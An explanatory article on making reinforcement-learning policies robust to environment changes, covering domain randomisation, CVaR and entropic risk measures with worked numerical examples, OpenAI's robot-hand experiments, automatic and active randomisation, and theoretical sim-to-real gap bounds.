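# Domain randomisation and risk-sensitive training as ways to make reinforcement-learning policies robust to environment changes

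## Environment changes, randomised training and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network. Such networks often do badly when the environment changes, for example when a floor has less friction than in the simulator, a load weighs more, or customers order from different parts of town. Two broad remedies are domain randomisation, which varies the training data by drawing friction, weight and similar quantities at random so that the network trains in many environments, and risk-sensitive training, which changes the objective so that bad outcomes count for more than they do in an average.

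### A drone that balances a pendulum

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, might have to keep a pendulum balanced upright on top of it. Many times a second, the drone's controller receives observations (positions, velocities and the pendulum's angle) and sends commands to the rotors. The policy is the rule that picks the action from the observations, here a neural network. The reward can be very simple. In the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, a standard exercise with a cart in place of the drone, the agent earns +1 for every time step in which the pole leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from the vertical. An episode is one attempt, and the return is the total reward collected in it. Many studies discount the return by multiplying a reward t steps into the episode by γ^t, for some γ slightly below 1. Gusts, sensor noise and the starting position make the return vary between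 episodes even under the same policy, so the usual objective is the expected return, the average over this random variation.

The drone's weight also affects the return, but unlike the gusts, it is fixed for a given drone. Such fixed quantities are called environment parameters. Another is the motor time constant, the time a rotor takes to close about 63% of the gap to its commanded speed. If the motors are slower than those in training, a correction that used to catch the pendulum arrives late.

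In *GzDRL*, a paper about a training framework for the robot simulator Gazebo, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained two policies on this task. One trained in the nominal environment, which keeps the default parameters fixed. For the other, the simulator multiplied the drone's mass, inertia (resistance to being turned) and motor time constants by separate random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. The randomised policy scored slightly lower during training, at 398 against 428. On 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters, it scored 643 and the fixed-parameter policy scored 440.

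That is a gain of 46% from variations of at most a tenth, and choosing between the two policies by their training scores would have meant picking the worse one. The results show that the randomised policy did much better on the randomised tests, but not that the fixed-parameter policy collapsed when the drone changed, since it scored no lower on those tests than in training. The paper reports no test of both policies on the nominal drone, so we cannot tell whether randomisation lowered performance there. It also does not say how many training runs each score is based on, which matters because runs differ by chance. On a simpler hovering task, Haridevan and colleagues found that changing only the random seed moved the final return by about 7% (one standard deviation, over five runs). Such variation probably does not explain a 46% gap. The randomised policy's scores also varied more in absolute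 terms, with a deviation of 232 around the mean against 176 for the fixed-parameter policy.

A distribution shift is a difference between the environments a policy encounters in training and those it encounters in use. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) trained a pole-balancing agent with a pole length of 0.5 and tested it at lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. An agent trained with the ordinary objective performed markedly worse when the pole length changed. The shift need not be physical, and in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) give the example of travel patterns after the arrival of Covid, which transport operators' earlier data would not have contained.

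### The average that domain randomisation maximises

Write ξ for the environment parameters, θ for the adjustable numbers inside the policy's network, and R for the return. In one fixed environment the objective is the expected return J(θ, ξ) = E[R | θ, ξ]. Domain randomisation adds a second average, over parameters drawn from a training distribution p(ξ). In the notation of Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review of the field, the objective is

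$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

The inner average is over chance events in an episode with the drone held fixed, and the outer average is over different drones. In practice, both are estimated from samples. The simulator draws a ξ, and the policy flies one or more episodes. The learning algorithm then updates θ from the returns in the usual way, and this simplicity is much of the method's appeal.

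The remaining choices are which parameters to vary under p and how widely. Muratore and colleagues advise starting with a few parameters known to matter, since the computation needed to estimate the outer average grows exponentially with their number. They also warn that too little variation defeats the purpose of randomising, while too much stops the policy from learning anything. The range also determines whether p gives some probability to environments like the one the policy will meet. If p only covers masses between 0.9 and 1.1 times the nominal value, the objective doesn't include a drone that is 30% too heavy.

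Redrawing the parameters once per episode and redrawing them at every time step define different problems. Most studies redraw once per episode, by convention more than by theory, according to the review; redrawing at every step would make returns much noisier and would often mean rebuilding the simulation each time. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, show how the choice changes the expected return with a small example. An agent collects a reward of 1 at each step and survives to the next with probability X, where X is unknown and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, drawing a fresh X at every step gives an expected return of 1/(1 − 0.45), about 1.82. Drawing X once and keeping it gives the average of 1/(1 − 0.9X), about 2.56, because high values of X then persist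 from step to step. A robot's mass does not change from moment to moment, so it should be modelled with one draw per episode.

A high average return can hide poor performance in some environments. Suppose one policy earns 600 with four of five possible drone weights and 100 with the fifth, while another earns 480 with all five. Domain randomisation favours the first because its average is 500, but anyone whose drone might have the fifth weight would not. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that a policy that does well on average over the training environments may have given up performance in some of them to gain it in others. Randomising the data does not prevent this by itself, so the objective has to change.

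### CVaR and the entropic risk measure

A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number. The average is the risk-neutral measure. A risk-averse measure values an uncertain return below its average, and a risk-seeking measure values it above. Many risk measures are in use, but two recur throughout the work on robustness.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst stated fraction α of outcomes. Let q_u be the u-quantile, the level at or below which a fraction u of returns fall. Then

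$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(R)\,du .$$

An invented example has ten equally likely returns: 100, 300, 400, 400, 500, 500, 500, 600, 600, 600. Their average is 450. CVaR at 20% is the average of the worst two, which is 200. At 10% it is the worst return, at 50% it is 340, and at 100% it is the average of all ten. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile, but *Return Capping* (2025) rightly limits that definition to continuous distributions. In this example, the shorthand at 30% would include both 400s and give 300, but the correct value is the average of the worst three, 267.

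The entropic risk measure uses every outcome, with a parameter β to set the attitude to risk:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big].$$

When β is negative, e^{βR} is largest for the lowest returns, so those returns get the most weight in the expectation. For the same ten returns and β = −0.002, the average of e^{−0.002R} is 0.4273. Its logarithm is −0.850, and dividing by −0.002 gives 425, which is 25 below the mean. With β = +0.002, the measure is risk-seeking and gives 470.

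What β does becomes clearer from a series expansion. For small β,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]=1+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R]+\tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\mathbb{E}[R^2]+\mathcal{O}(\beta^3).$$

Now apply log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + … and keep terms up to β². The result is β E[R] + (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²), and the second bracket is the variance. Dividing by β leaves

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]=\mathbb{E}[R]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[R]+\mathcal{O}(\beta^2).$$

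So for a small negative β, maximising the measure trades average return for lower variance at a fixed rate. The ten returns have a variance of 22,500, and with β = −0.002 the approximation gives 450 − 22.5 = 427.5, close to the exact 425. The approximation quickly gets worse as β becomes more negative. At β = −0.01 it gives 337.5, while the exact value is 303, because the neglected terms now account for much of the effect of the single return of 100. As β goes to minus infinity, the measure tends to the worst outcome.

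| Measure applied to the ten returns | Value |
|---|---|
| Average | 450 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 340 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 200 |
| Entropic, β = −0.002 | 425 |
| Entropic, β = −0.01 | 303 |
| Entropic, β = +0.002 | 470 |

The choice between CVaR and the entropic risk measure depends partly on how much of the data each one uses. A training method that estimates the CVaR gradient from a batch of 100 episodes at α = 20% learns from 20 of them and discards the other 80. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, say this leads to slow learning, no credit for episodes that went well (earlier work named this "blindness to success"), and no gradient if the worst episodes all have the same return. Enders and colleagues prefer the entropic measure because it uses all the data. They also say that CVaR gives no explicit control over the trade-off between average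 return and risk, which seems too strong, since α can be set anywhere between the worst case and the plain average. A practical advantage of CVaR is that "the worst tenth" means the same thing in any task, whereas the entropic measure's β depends on the units of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, β = −0.002 behaves as −0.02 did before. Both measures affect training in much the same way as reweighting the data towards bad outcomes.

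### Bad luck and the wrong drone

The drone may get a low return because it met a gust or because it is heavier than the policy was prepared for. Gusts are within-environment randomness, which remains even when the environment's parameters are fixed. Not knowing the drone's weight is a case of model uncertainty, or uncertainty about which environment the policy will face. The literature often calls the first kind aleatoric (or aleatory) and the second epistemic. Domain randomisation makes model uncertainty look like within-environment randomness, since the drone's weight is also drawn at random during training. Muratore and colleagues note that the distribution over simulators can be read as a statement of uncertainty about the real environment.

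Suppose the ten returns above came from five drone weights, with two equally likely outcomes at each weight. They could have come about in either of these ways:

| Mass relative to nominal | Returns of policy A | Returns of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 600, 600 | 500, 600 |
| 0.95 | 500, 600 | 300, 600 |
| 1.00 | 500, 500 | 400, 500 |
| 1.05 | 400, 400 | 400, 500 |
| 1.10 | 100, 300 | 100, 600 |

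The two policies have the same ten returns, so the average is 450 for both and the worst fifth of all episodes averages 200 for both. But A's results depend mostly on the weight, and B's mostly on luck. The variance splits accordingly, by a standard identity:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R]=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid\xi)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\xi\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\xi]\big).$$

For A the two terms are 2,500 from luck and 20,000 from weight. For B they are 18,500 and 4,000.

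Applying CVaR to the average return at each weight favours B, because the worst fifth is then the single worst weight, 1.10, where A averages 200 and B averages 350. Applying it to luck instead, by taking the worse of the two outcomes at each weight and averaging those over the weights, favours A by 420 to 340. Both procedures are called "risk-sensitive" and use the same risk measure on the same returns, but they rank the policies in opposite orders, so it is worth checking what an experiment applied the measure to. The first procedure suits someone worried about how a policy will perform on an unfamiliar drone.

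Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, set out this choice in terms of where the exponential goes. Their objective for model uncertainty first averages over luck inside each environment and only then applies the entropic measure across environments:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\xi]\big)\Big].$$

With β = −0.002 this gives 429 for A and 446 for B. The alternative applies the exponential directly to each return. The paper describes this alternative as sensitive only to the environment's inherent randomness, which cannot be quite right. Without that randomness, each return would equal its environment's average, and the two objectives would be the same. When returns are pooled from many environments, the alternative responds to both kinds of uncertainty, as the equal scores of A and B on the pooled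 list suggest.

A risk measure can penalise randomness in the environment, uncertainty about the model, or both. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that model uncertainty matters more for systems such as self-driving cars, which behave almost deterministically and mostly surprise their designers because of what the designers did not know. The argument is good, but their experiments give it little support, since the risk-averse and risk-neutral policies behaved almost identically in a small grid world. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) penalise both together. They train from a fixed dataset, with no further trials, and use disagreement among a collection of learned models to represent model uncertainty. Suppose each model predicts the next state with standard deviation σ_A, and the predictions vary between models with standard deviation σ_E. For normal distributions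 and a value that changes linearly with the state, the variance in value is then proportional to σ_A² + σ_E². A single risk measure over the mixture therefore penalises both actions with highly variable outcomes and actions that the data hardly cover. In their one-step illustration, the ordinary objective chose an action outside the data, where the models were wrong. CVaR over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes chose an action inside the data, but not the one with the best average there, because that action's outcomes varied too much. *One Risk to Rule Them All* applies the risk measure at every step, whereas the formulas above apply it once to the whole return. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) handles the two sources of risk separately, with a loss function for randomness in the environment and a risk measure over beliefs about the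 environment.

The model-uncertainty version has the closest link to domain randomisation. Benyamine and colleagues give it a general form,

$$\max_\theta\ \rho_{\xi\sim p}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\theta,\xi]\big),$$

where ρ is any risk measure. If ρ is the average, this is the domain-randomisation objective. If ρ is the minimum, it is worst-case training, and CVaR and the entropic measure lie in between. The intermediate choices have a computational price. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies heavily on dynamic programming, which works out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, and under a further monotonicity or continuity condition, Benyamine and colleagues prove that this step-by-step recursion is available only for the average, the worst case and the best case. Training with CVaR across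 environments has to proceed some other way, for instance by adjusting the policy from the returns of whole episodes.

A designer can change the training distribution p or the risk measure ρ in the formula, but the effect of ρ depends on p. If p contains only the nominal environment, ρ has just one expected return to act on, and every measure discussed here gives that same number. A risk-averse objective trained in a single environment can respond only to chance variation in returns within that environment. Caution about this variation may still carry over to changes that training never included. When Noorani and colleagues trained a policy at one pole length with the entropic type of objective, it held up better at other lengths than its risk-neutral counterpart. Whether to change the training distribution, the objective, or both when preparing a policy for a changed environment depends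 on how reliable this carry-over is and how much it lowers performance in the nominal environment.

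## A robot hand trained in randomised simulation

Haridevan and colleagues trained and tested their drone in the same simulator. In 2018 OpenAI applied domain randomisation to a harder problem, controlling a real robot hand with a policy trained only in simulation. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the hand learned to turn a block in its palm. A year later OpenAI extended the method to a Rubik's cube.

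### Turning a block

The robot was a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered hand in which 20 motors pull tendons to move 24 joints. About twelve times a second, the policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block and chose how far to move each motor. Its task was to turn the block to within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of a target orientation, then do the same for a new target. The reward at each step was the reduction in the remaining angle, plus 5 for reaching the target or minus 20 for dropping the block. The score was the number of targets reached, up to 50, before the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

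The simulator was a rough copy of this machine. It turned the joints directly, without tendons, and treated fingers and block as rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues first calibrated it. They recorded a few minutes of finger movements on the real hand and adjusted 264 simulator values until the simulated joints moved in much the same way. Then they randomised around the calibrated values. At the start of every episode the simulator drew these physical properties and held them fixed until the end:

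| Property | Random change to the default value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | × 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Masses of the block and the parts of the hand | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | × 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Joint damping (resistance to movement) | × 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Strength of the motors' response | × 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Joint limits | + normal noise, standard deviation 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, along each axis | + normal noise, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² |

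Other randomisations approximated effects that the simulator did not model. In each episode, every motor had a 50% chance of being delayed by 80 milliseconds. The joints had some slack, small random forces pushed the block, and the motion-capture system occasionally lost track of a fingertip for a second. The team also added noise to the observations. For a version that located the block with three cameras, the simulator also varied colours, materials, lights and camera positions. The delays and slack lasted for a whole episode, while the pushes and part of the noise changed from step to step, so training combined model uncertainty with randomness within each environment.

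### Removing the randomisations

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested which randomisations mattered by training policies without some or all of them and running ten trials of each policy on the real hand.

| Randomisations in training | Median targets in a row | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 18.8 |
| All except observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| All except physical properties | 2 | 3.5 |
| All except unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
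| None | 0 | 1.1 |

The team alternated between the policies during these trials so that changes in the robot's state would affect them all alike. But each row comes from one trained policy and ten trials, and the full method's ten scores ranged from 1 to 50. The drop from 13 to 8.5 could easily be chance, but the drop to 2 is much harder to explain that way, since the policy trained without varied physics never scored above 7. Observation noise mattered more when cameras located the block, because cameras are less precise than motion capture. Without observation noise, the camera version's median fell from 11.5 to 3.5.

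Even with everything randomised, the real hand did much worse than the simulated one, whose median was 50. A policy also needed about 100 years of simulated experience to learn the task in the randomised simulator, compared with about 3 years to do as well in the plain one. On 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), training took 50 hours instead of an hour and a half.

The policy also needed memory. Its network was an LSTM, which carries information forward from step to step, so its actions could depend on how the block had responded earlier. In the plain simulator, a network without memory learned the task as well and as fast as the LSTM. In the randomised simulator it did worse, and on the real hand it reached a median of 3.5. Its real-hand trials took place at a different time from the LSTM's, so the state of the robot may explain part of the gap. There is more direct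 evidence for the role of memory in the LSTM's internal state, which after five seconds of handling was enough to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. Policies with memory are also central to later proofs about domain randomisation.

### Widening the ranges automatically

When Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) retested the 2018 policy on the hand for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, the median number of targets it reached had fallen from 13 to 2. The team had since modified the hand, for instance by extending the rubber on the fingertips, and they presume that such changes caused the drop. A new policy, trained with the old randomisation ranges in an improved simulator, averaged 42.5 targets in simulation but only 2.7 on the hand. The old ranges had worked in 2018 because the team had spent months tuning them, going back and forth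 between the simulator and the robot. The team had therefore used a good deal of real data to choose the ranges, even though the policy itself never trained on any.

Automatic domain randomisation replaces most of this tuning with a rule. Each parameter i has a range from φᵢᴸ to φᵢᴴ, and the algorithm adjusts the two ends separately:

1. Start with both ends at the calibrated value, so that there is only one environment.
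2. Pick a parameter at random and fix it at the lower or upper end of its range. Draw all the other parameters from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many targets it reaches.
4. After 240 results for the same end, take their average. If it is 20 or more, move that end outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inwards by 0.02. Then clear the record and continue.

Half of the simulation runs carry out these tests, the other half draw every parameter from its range, and the policy learns from both. The steps are small. For example, the simulated Rubik's cube had a size of 5.7 cm times e^{0.15λ}, where λ is the parameter whose range the algorithm adjusts, so one step changes the size of the largest cube by 0.3%. By the end of training, the sizes ran from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Reaching 6.6 cm takes about 49 outward steps, which require nearly 12,000 episodes with the size fixed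 at the upper end of its range.

The rule stops widening a parameter's range where the policy fails, which keeps impossible environments from dominating training. But it tests one end of one range at a time and averages over the other parameters. A policy could pass all these tests and still fail when several parameters are extreme at once, much as a high average can hide poor performance at one drone weight. The test episodes also shift the training distribution, because at least half of all episodes have some parameter at the edge of its range.

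To measure how broad the ranges have become, Akkaya and colleagues average the logarithms of their widths over the d parameters:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\big).$$

The exponential of this number is the geometric mean of the widths, in the algorithm's own units. For the block task, the results were:

| Training | Mean range width | Mean score in simulation | Mean score on the hand | Median on the hand |
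|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges fixed by hand, 14 days | at most 0.71 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, 0.6 days | 0.41 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, 4 days | 0.87 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, 14 days | 1.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, long run at larger scale (XL) | 1.36 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, long run at larger scale (XXL) | 1.48 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The automatic policies improve as their ranges widen, but they also trained for longer, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the wider ranges. The two 14-day policies offer a fairer comparison because they had the same computing power and settings. The policy trained on hand-picked ranges did slightly better in simulation, where the tests used those same ranges, but on the real hand it averaged 2.7, against 13.3 for the automatic policy. As with the drone, choosing by simulated score would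 have meant picking the worse policy. The standard errors over ten trials are 1.1 and 3.6 respectively, so chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain the gap, but the comparison includes only one training run of each kind.

The final ranges for the block were far wider than those of 2018. Its size varied by about 16% in each direction instead of 5%, its mass from 23 to 179 grams around an average of 78, and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s². The team also trained new policies from scratch with fixed ranges copied from different stages of the automatic run. All of them reached high simulated scores much later than the run that widened its ranges gradually, and the widest ranges took longest to learn.

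### The Rubik's cube

Standard software computed the moves that would solve the cube. The hand had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and had to perform the same scramble of 26 face rotations and 17 flips, which is as hard as solving the cube from that scramble. Almost all scrambled cubes can be solved in fewer than 26 rotations.

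The best policy completed the whole scramble in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six. It averaged 26.8 successful moves out of a possible 50. The maximum was higher than the scramble's 43 moves because a trial that completed the scramble continued by reversing it. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When cameras had to supply the angles as well, the policy completed half the scramble twice and never completed all of it. In the fair 14-day comparison, the policy trained with automatic randomisation averaged 3.8 moves and the one trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 1.8, so most of the final performance came from months of further training at larger scale. That training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, on 64 GPUs and 29,440 processor cores. The total includes training done while the simulator, the algorithm and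 the network were changed many times, so a team repeating the work with the final design might need less.

The policy seems to have worked partly by adapting to the cube it was holding. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues wiped the policy's memory partway through, the flips slowed down again and then recovered. Policies trained on broader ranges also stored more information about their environment. In the block task, predictions of the block's size from the policy's internal state were right 68% of the time for the narrowest automatic ranges and 83% for the XL run. The team hypothesised that when environments vary enough, a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for each one, so it learns to identify the environment instead. The results fit this hypothesis,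 though longer training could also have improved the memory.

### What randomisation requires

Domain randomisation needs a simulator whose parameters can be set, and the default settings still matter. On a simplified cube with only two moving faces, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 rotations on the real hand. A policy trained after better calibration and with a more accurate model of the finger joints averaged 14.3, though both averages have wide margins of error because each policy had only ten trials.

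Randomisation also requires knowing which parameters matter. The 2018 team failed to get more than a few rotations in a row with a ball, perhaps because they had not randomised any parameters that govern rolling. Randomising parameters also can't cover effects that the simulator doesn't represent. To account for such effects, the 2019 team used a small network with random weights to disturb the hand's commands and push the cube, and drew new weights for every episode. In simulated tests, this helped more than an adversary, a network trained to make the policy fail. The team attributes the difference to the greater diversity of random disturbances.

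The experience figures show that this training takes a lot of computing power. The network must also handle the variety of simulated environments. For the Rubik's cube, the team doubled the number of units in each layer and kept the network's memory.

If the ranges are too narrow, the real robot may lie outside them. The clearest example is the network that estimated the cube's position and orientation from camera images. When trained without randomised images, its average orientation error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real photographs, about the same as a random guess. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. Ranges that are too wide slow training and may include tasks that no policy can do. They can also make a policy needlessly cautious, as happened with a walking robot.

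### A walking robot that did not need it

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) question whether randomised physics is needed. They trained policies to make a four-legged robot, Laikago, trot and pace in a simulator with fixed parameters, and the policies worked on the real robot without further training. Earlier researchers had tried direct transfer with the same robot model and similar gaits, but failed.

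Under a fixed-parameter policy, the trotting robot stayed upright in simulation with about 9 kg of extra load and with control delays of up to 17 milliseconds. The real robot managed 10 kg and 16 milliseconds. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the real delay was under 4 milliseconds. The simulator's likely errors were therefore well within what the policy could tolerate, so randomisation could improve robustness to them only slightly.

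Xie and colleagues trace the earlier failure to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity and used soft motor control, in which the joints give way under load. Without the velocity estimate, or with much stiffer motors, policies failed on the real robot with or without randomised training. In the version without velocity, randomisation raised the tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds but halved the extra load the robot could carry, from 18 to 9 kg, even though training had varied the robot's mass. In the standard design, it lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Randomising only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, helped the policy cope with delays of up to 32 milliseconds, in simulation and on the robot.

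The conclusion that randomisation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" holds for this robot and these gaits. For the hand, leaving it out reduced the median from 13 to 0, probably because the hand's simulator was less accurate. It left out the hand's tendons, slack and soft contacts, whereas Laikago's masses and delays were close to their simulated values. Xie and colleagues expect a larger gap between simulation and reality for running and jumping. They advise measuring in simulation how much error a policy tolerates, and randomising only the parameters whose real errors might be larger. This is sensible where someone can estimate those errors, but it would have been hard to do for the hand.

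### Sampling some environments more often

Uniform sampling within given ranges may spend much of the training on easy environments. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to find informative ones. The method differs from OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation, which is also abbreviated ADR. The simulator runs the current policy in both a reference environment with default parameters and a randomised one, and a discriminator network learns to tell which environment an episode came from. A group of sampling policies chooses the randomised environments and earns more reward when the discriminator is more confident that their episodes came from a randomised environment. Training therefore concentrates on environments where the policy behaves differently than it does in the reference environment. As the policy masters them, the difference fades and the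 sampling policies shift to other environments.

In a simulated moon landing, Mehta and colleagues varied the strength of the main engine from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weaker engines make landing harder. The policy trained with uniform sampling failed at the weak end of this range, while the one trained with active sampling nearly matched a policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11, a range the team had picked by hand. On two tasks with a small real robot arm, active sampling gave similar or better results than uniform sampling, and its results varied less. Each comparison used five trained policies and 25 goals per policy for every setting of the robot.

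The method depends on sensible outer limits. When the engine range started at 6 instead of 8, sampling concentrated on strengths too weak for any safe landing, and the policy degenerated. Mehta and colleagues consider this useful for diagnosis because it shows which part of a range is unreasonable. The failure also shows a weakness in the selection rule, because behaviour can differ from the reference in an environment where the policy can learn nothing. OpenAI's rule would have stopped widening the range there. Both methods give extra training to environments that are probably difficult, so they are closer to a risk-averse objective than plain domain randomisation is, although neither weights episodes by their returns.

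Neither rule determines whether the ranges are wide enough for the environment where the policy will be used. Some methods fit the training distribution to recorded data from the real system. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses such recordings only to decide when to stop widening the ranges. Its method trains a policy together with several critics, networks that estimate the future return. The critics are trained to be accurate on data from the default simulator and inaccurate on data from a slightly randomised one, so that they agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar data. If their estimates on the real recordings vary by more than a set threshold, the method widens the randomisation, counts the previous range as familiar, and trains further. Once the critics agree, the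 policy is considered ready.

The method is attractive because nobody has to try out an unfinished policy on a real machine. But agreement between critics mainly indicates that the recordings resemble the training data, and the critics could all predict that the policy will do badly. Danesh and colleagues also point out that the variation may never fall below the threshold, in which case someone has to reconsider the randomised parameters or the recordings.

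### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Training in randomised simulation is still standard for robot skills such as turning an object in the hand. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) traces this line of work back to OpenAI's and says that reinforcement learning in simulation "remains the workhorse". It also describes DrEureka, a system in which a language model writes the randomisation ranges. These ranges matched human-designed ones on dexterous manipulation.

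However, wider ranges do not reliably give better policies. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026), Hamed, Naik and colleagues trained policies for simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, at five levels of randomisation, from none to "extensive". Randomisation multiplied mass, damping, motor strength, friction and length by random factors. For mass, these factors ranged from 0.85 to 1.15 at the narrow level, 0.7 to 1.3 at the broad level and 0.5 to 1.8 at the extensive level. One set of 15 test environments stayed close to the defaults, and another 15 lay entirely outside the narrow ranges but inside the broad ones.

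In environments near the defaults, narrow randomisation often performed better than none, but widening the ranges further could undo the gain. Only the broad and extensive levels fully covered the shifted test environments, yet they did not consistently beat the narrow and moderate levels there. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, narrow randomisation did well in shifted environments outside its training range. Covering the test conditions therefore did not guarantee good performance and was not always necessary for it. Hamed and colleagues explain that broader ranges make the problem harder and leave less experience for each region.

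The choice of learning algorithm did not change these findings. The study compared PPO, which learns from fresh experience and which OpenAI used for the hand, with SAC, which reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. All three could benefit from randomisation, and none benefited consistently more than the others. PPO often reached a good policy sooner because its standard setup runs 2,048 simulations in parallel, while the other two ran one at a time. All the tests took place in simulation. Each transfer result comes from the best of several training runs, so a team that does only one run should expect lower scores.

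## What average training guarantees when a physical parameter is unknown

We can work out theoretically what including an environment in training guarantees if we assume that training finds the policy with the best average return over the randomised environments. How badly that policy can still do in one of them depends mainly on whether it can find out which environment it is in, and on how much return it loses in finding out.

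### Ten steps on an unknown floor

Suppose a robot acts for ten steps on a floor whose friction is high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. Action A earns 10 a step if friction is high and 0 if it is low. Action B does the reverse. Action C earns 6 a step either way and gives no information about the friction.

| Policy | Return, high friction | Return, low friction | Average | Worst fifth |
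|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Always C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A once, then B if A earned nothing | 100 | 90 | 98 | 90 |

Among policies that ignore the past, always playing A has the best average and always playing C has the best CVaR over the worst fifth, so the two objectives conflict. A policy with memory can avoid this conflict because it can infer the friction from the first reward. It loses one step's reward on the slippery floor but still beats both memoryless policies on both measures, so ordinary average training would already choose it.

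If the first wrong action instead ends the episode, as when a robot falls over, trying A once is as dangerous as committing to it, because the robot can't use what it has learned. A still averages 80 but earns 0 under low friction, so a risk-neutral learner picks A, while one that maximises return in the worst fifth of cases picks C. Playing C for k steps and then switching to A is a compromise. It averages 80 − 2k and earns 6k under low friction, so each step of delay lowers the average by 2 points and raises the return in the worst fifth by 6.

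A designer could get the same caution by changing the training distribution. If more than 40% of training episodes had low friction, A would average less than 60 and even a risk-neutral learner would pick C. A and C tie under CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, because low-friction episodes are a fifth of all outcomes and so 40% of the worst half. Memory makes these adjustments unnecessary only if the policy can find out the friction without losing too much reward.

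### How far the best average can fall short

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove general versions of these points. They model the simulator as a set of M environments that share their states, actions and rewards but differ in how the state changes after an action. Each one corresponds to a value of the hidden parameter. The real environment, with parameters ξ*, is in the set, but nobody knows which one it is. Training draws one environment uniformly at the start of each episode and, by assumption, finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return. The sim-to-real gap is what this policy π loses in the real environment compared with the best policy for that environment:

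$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi^*)-J(\pi,\xi^*).$$

In the first version of the floor example, the policy with memory has a gap of 0 under high friction and 10 under low friction. If the episode lasts H steps instead of ten, the gap is still at most 10. Always playing A loses 10H under low friction, and always playing C loses 4H under either friction level. Chen and colleagues scale rewards so that no policy can lose more than H in total, so a guarantee is useful when it grows more slowly than H.

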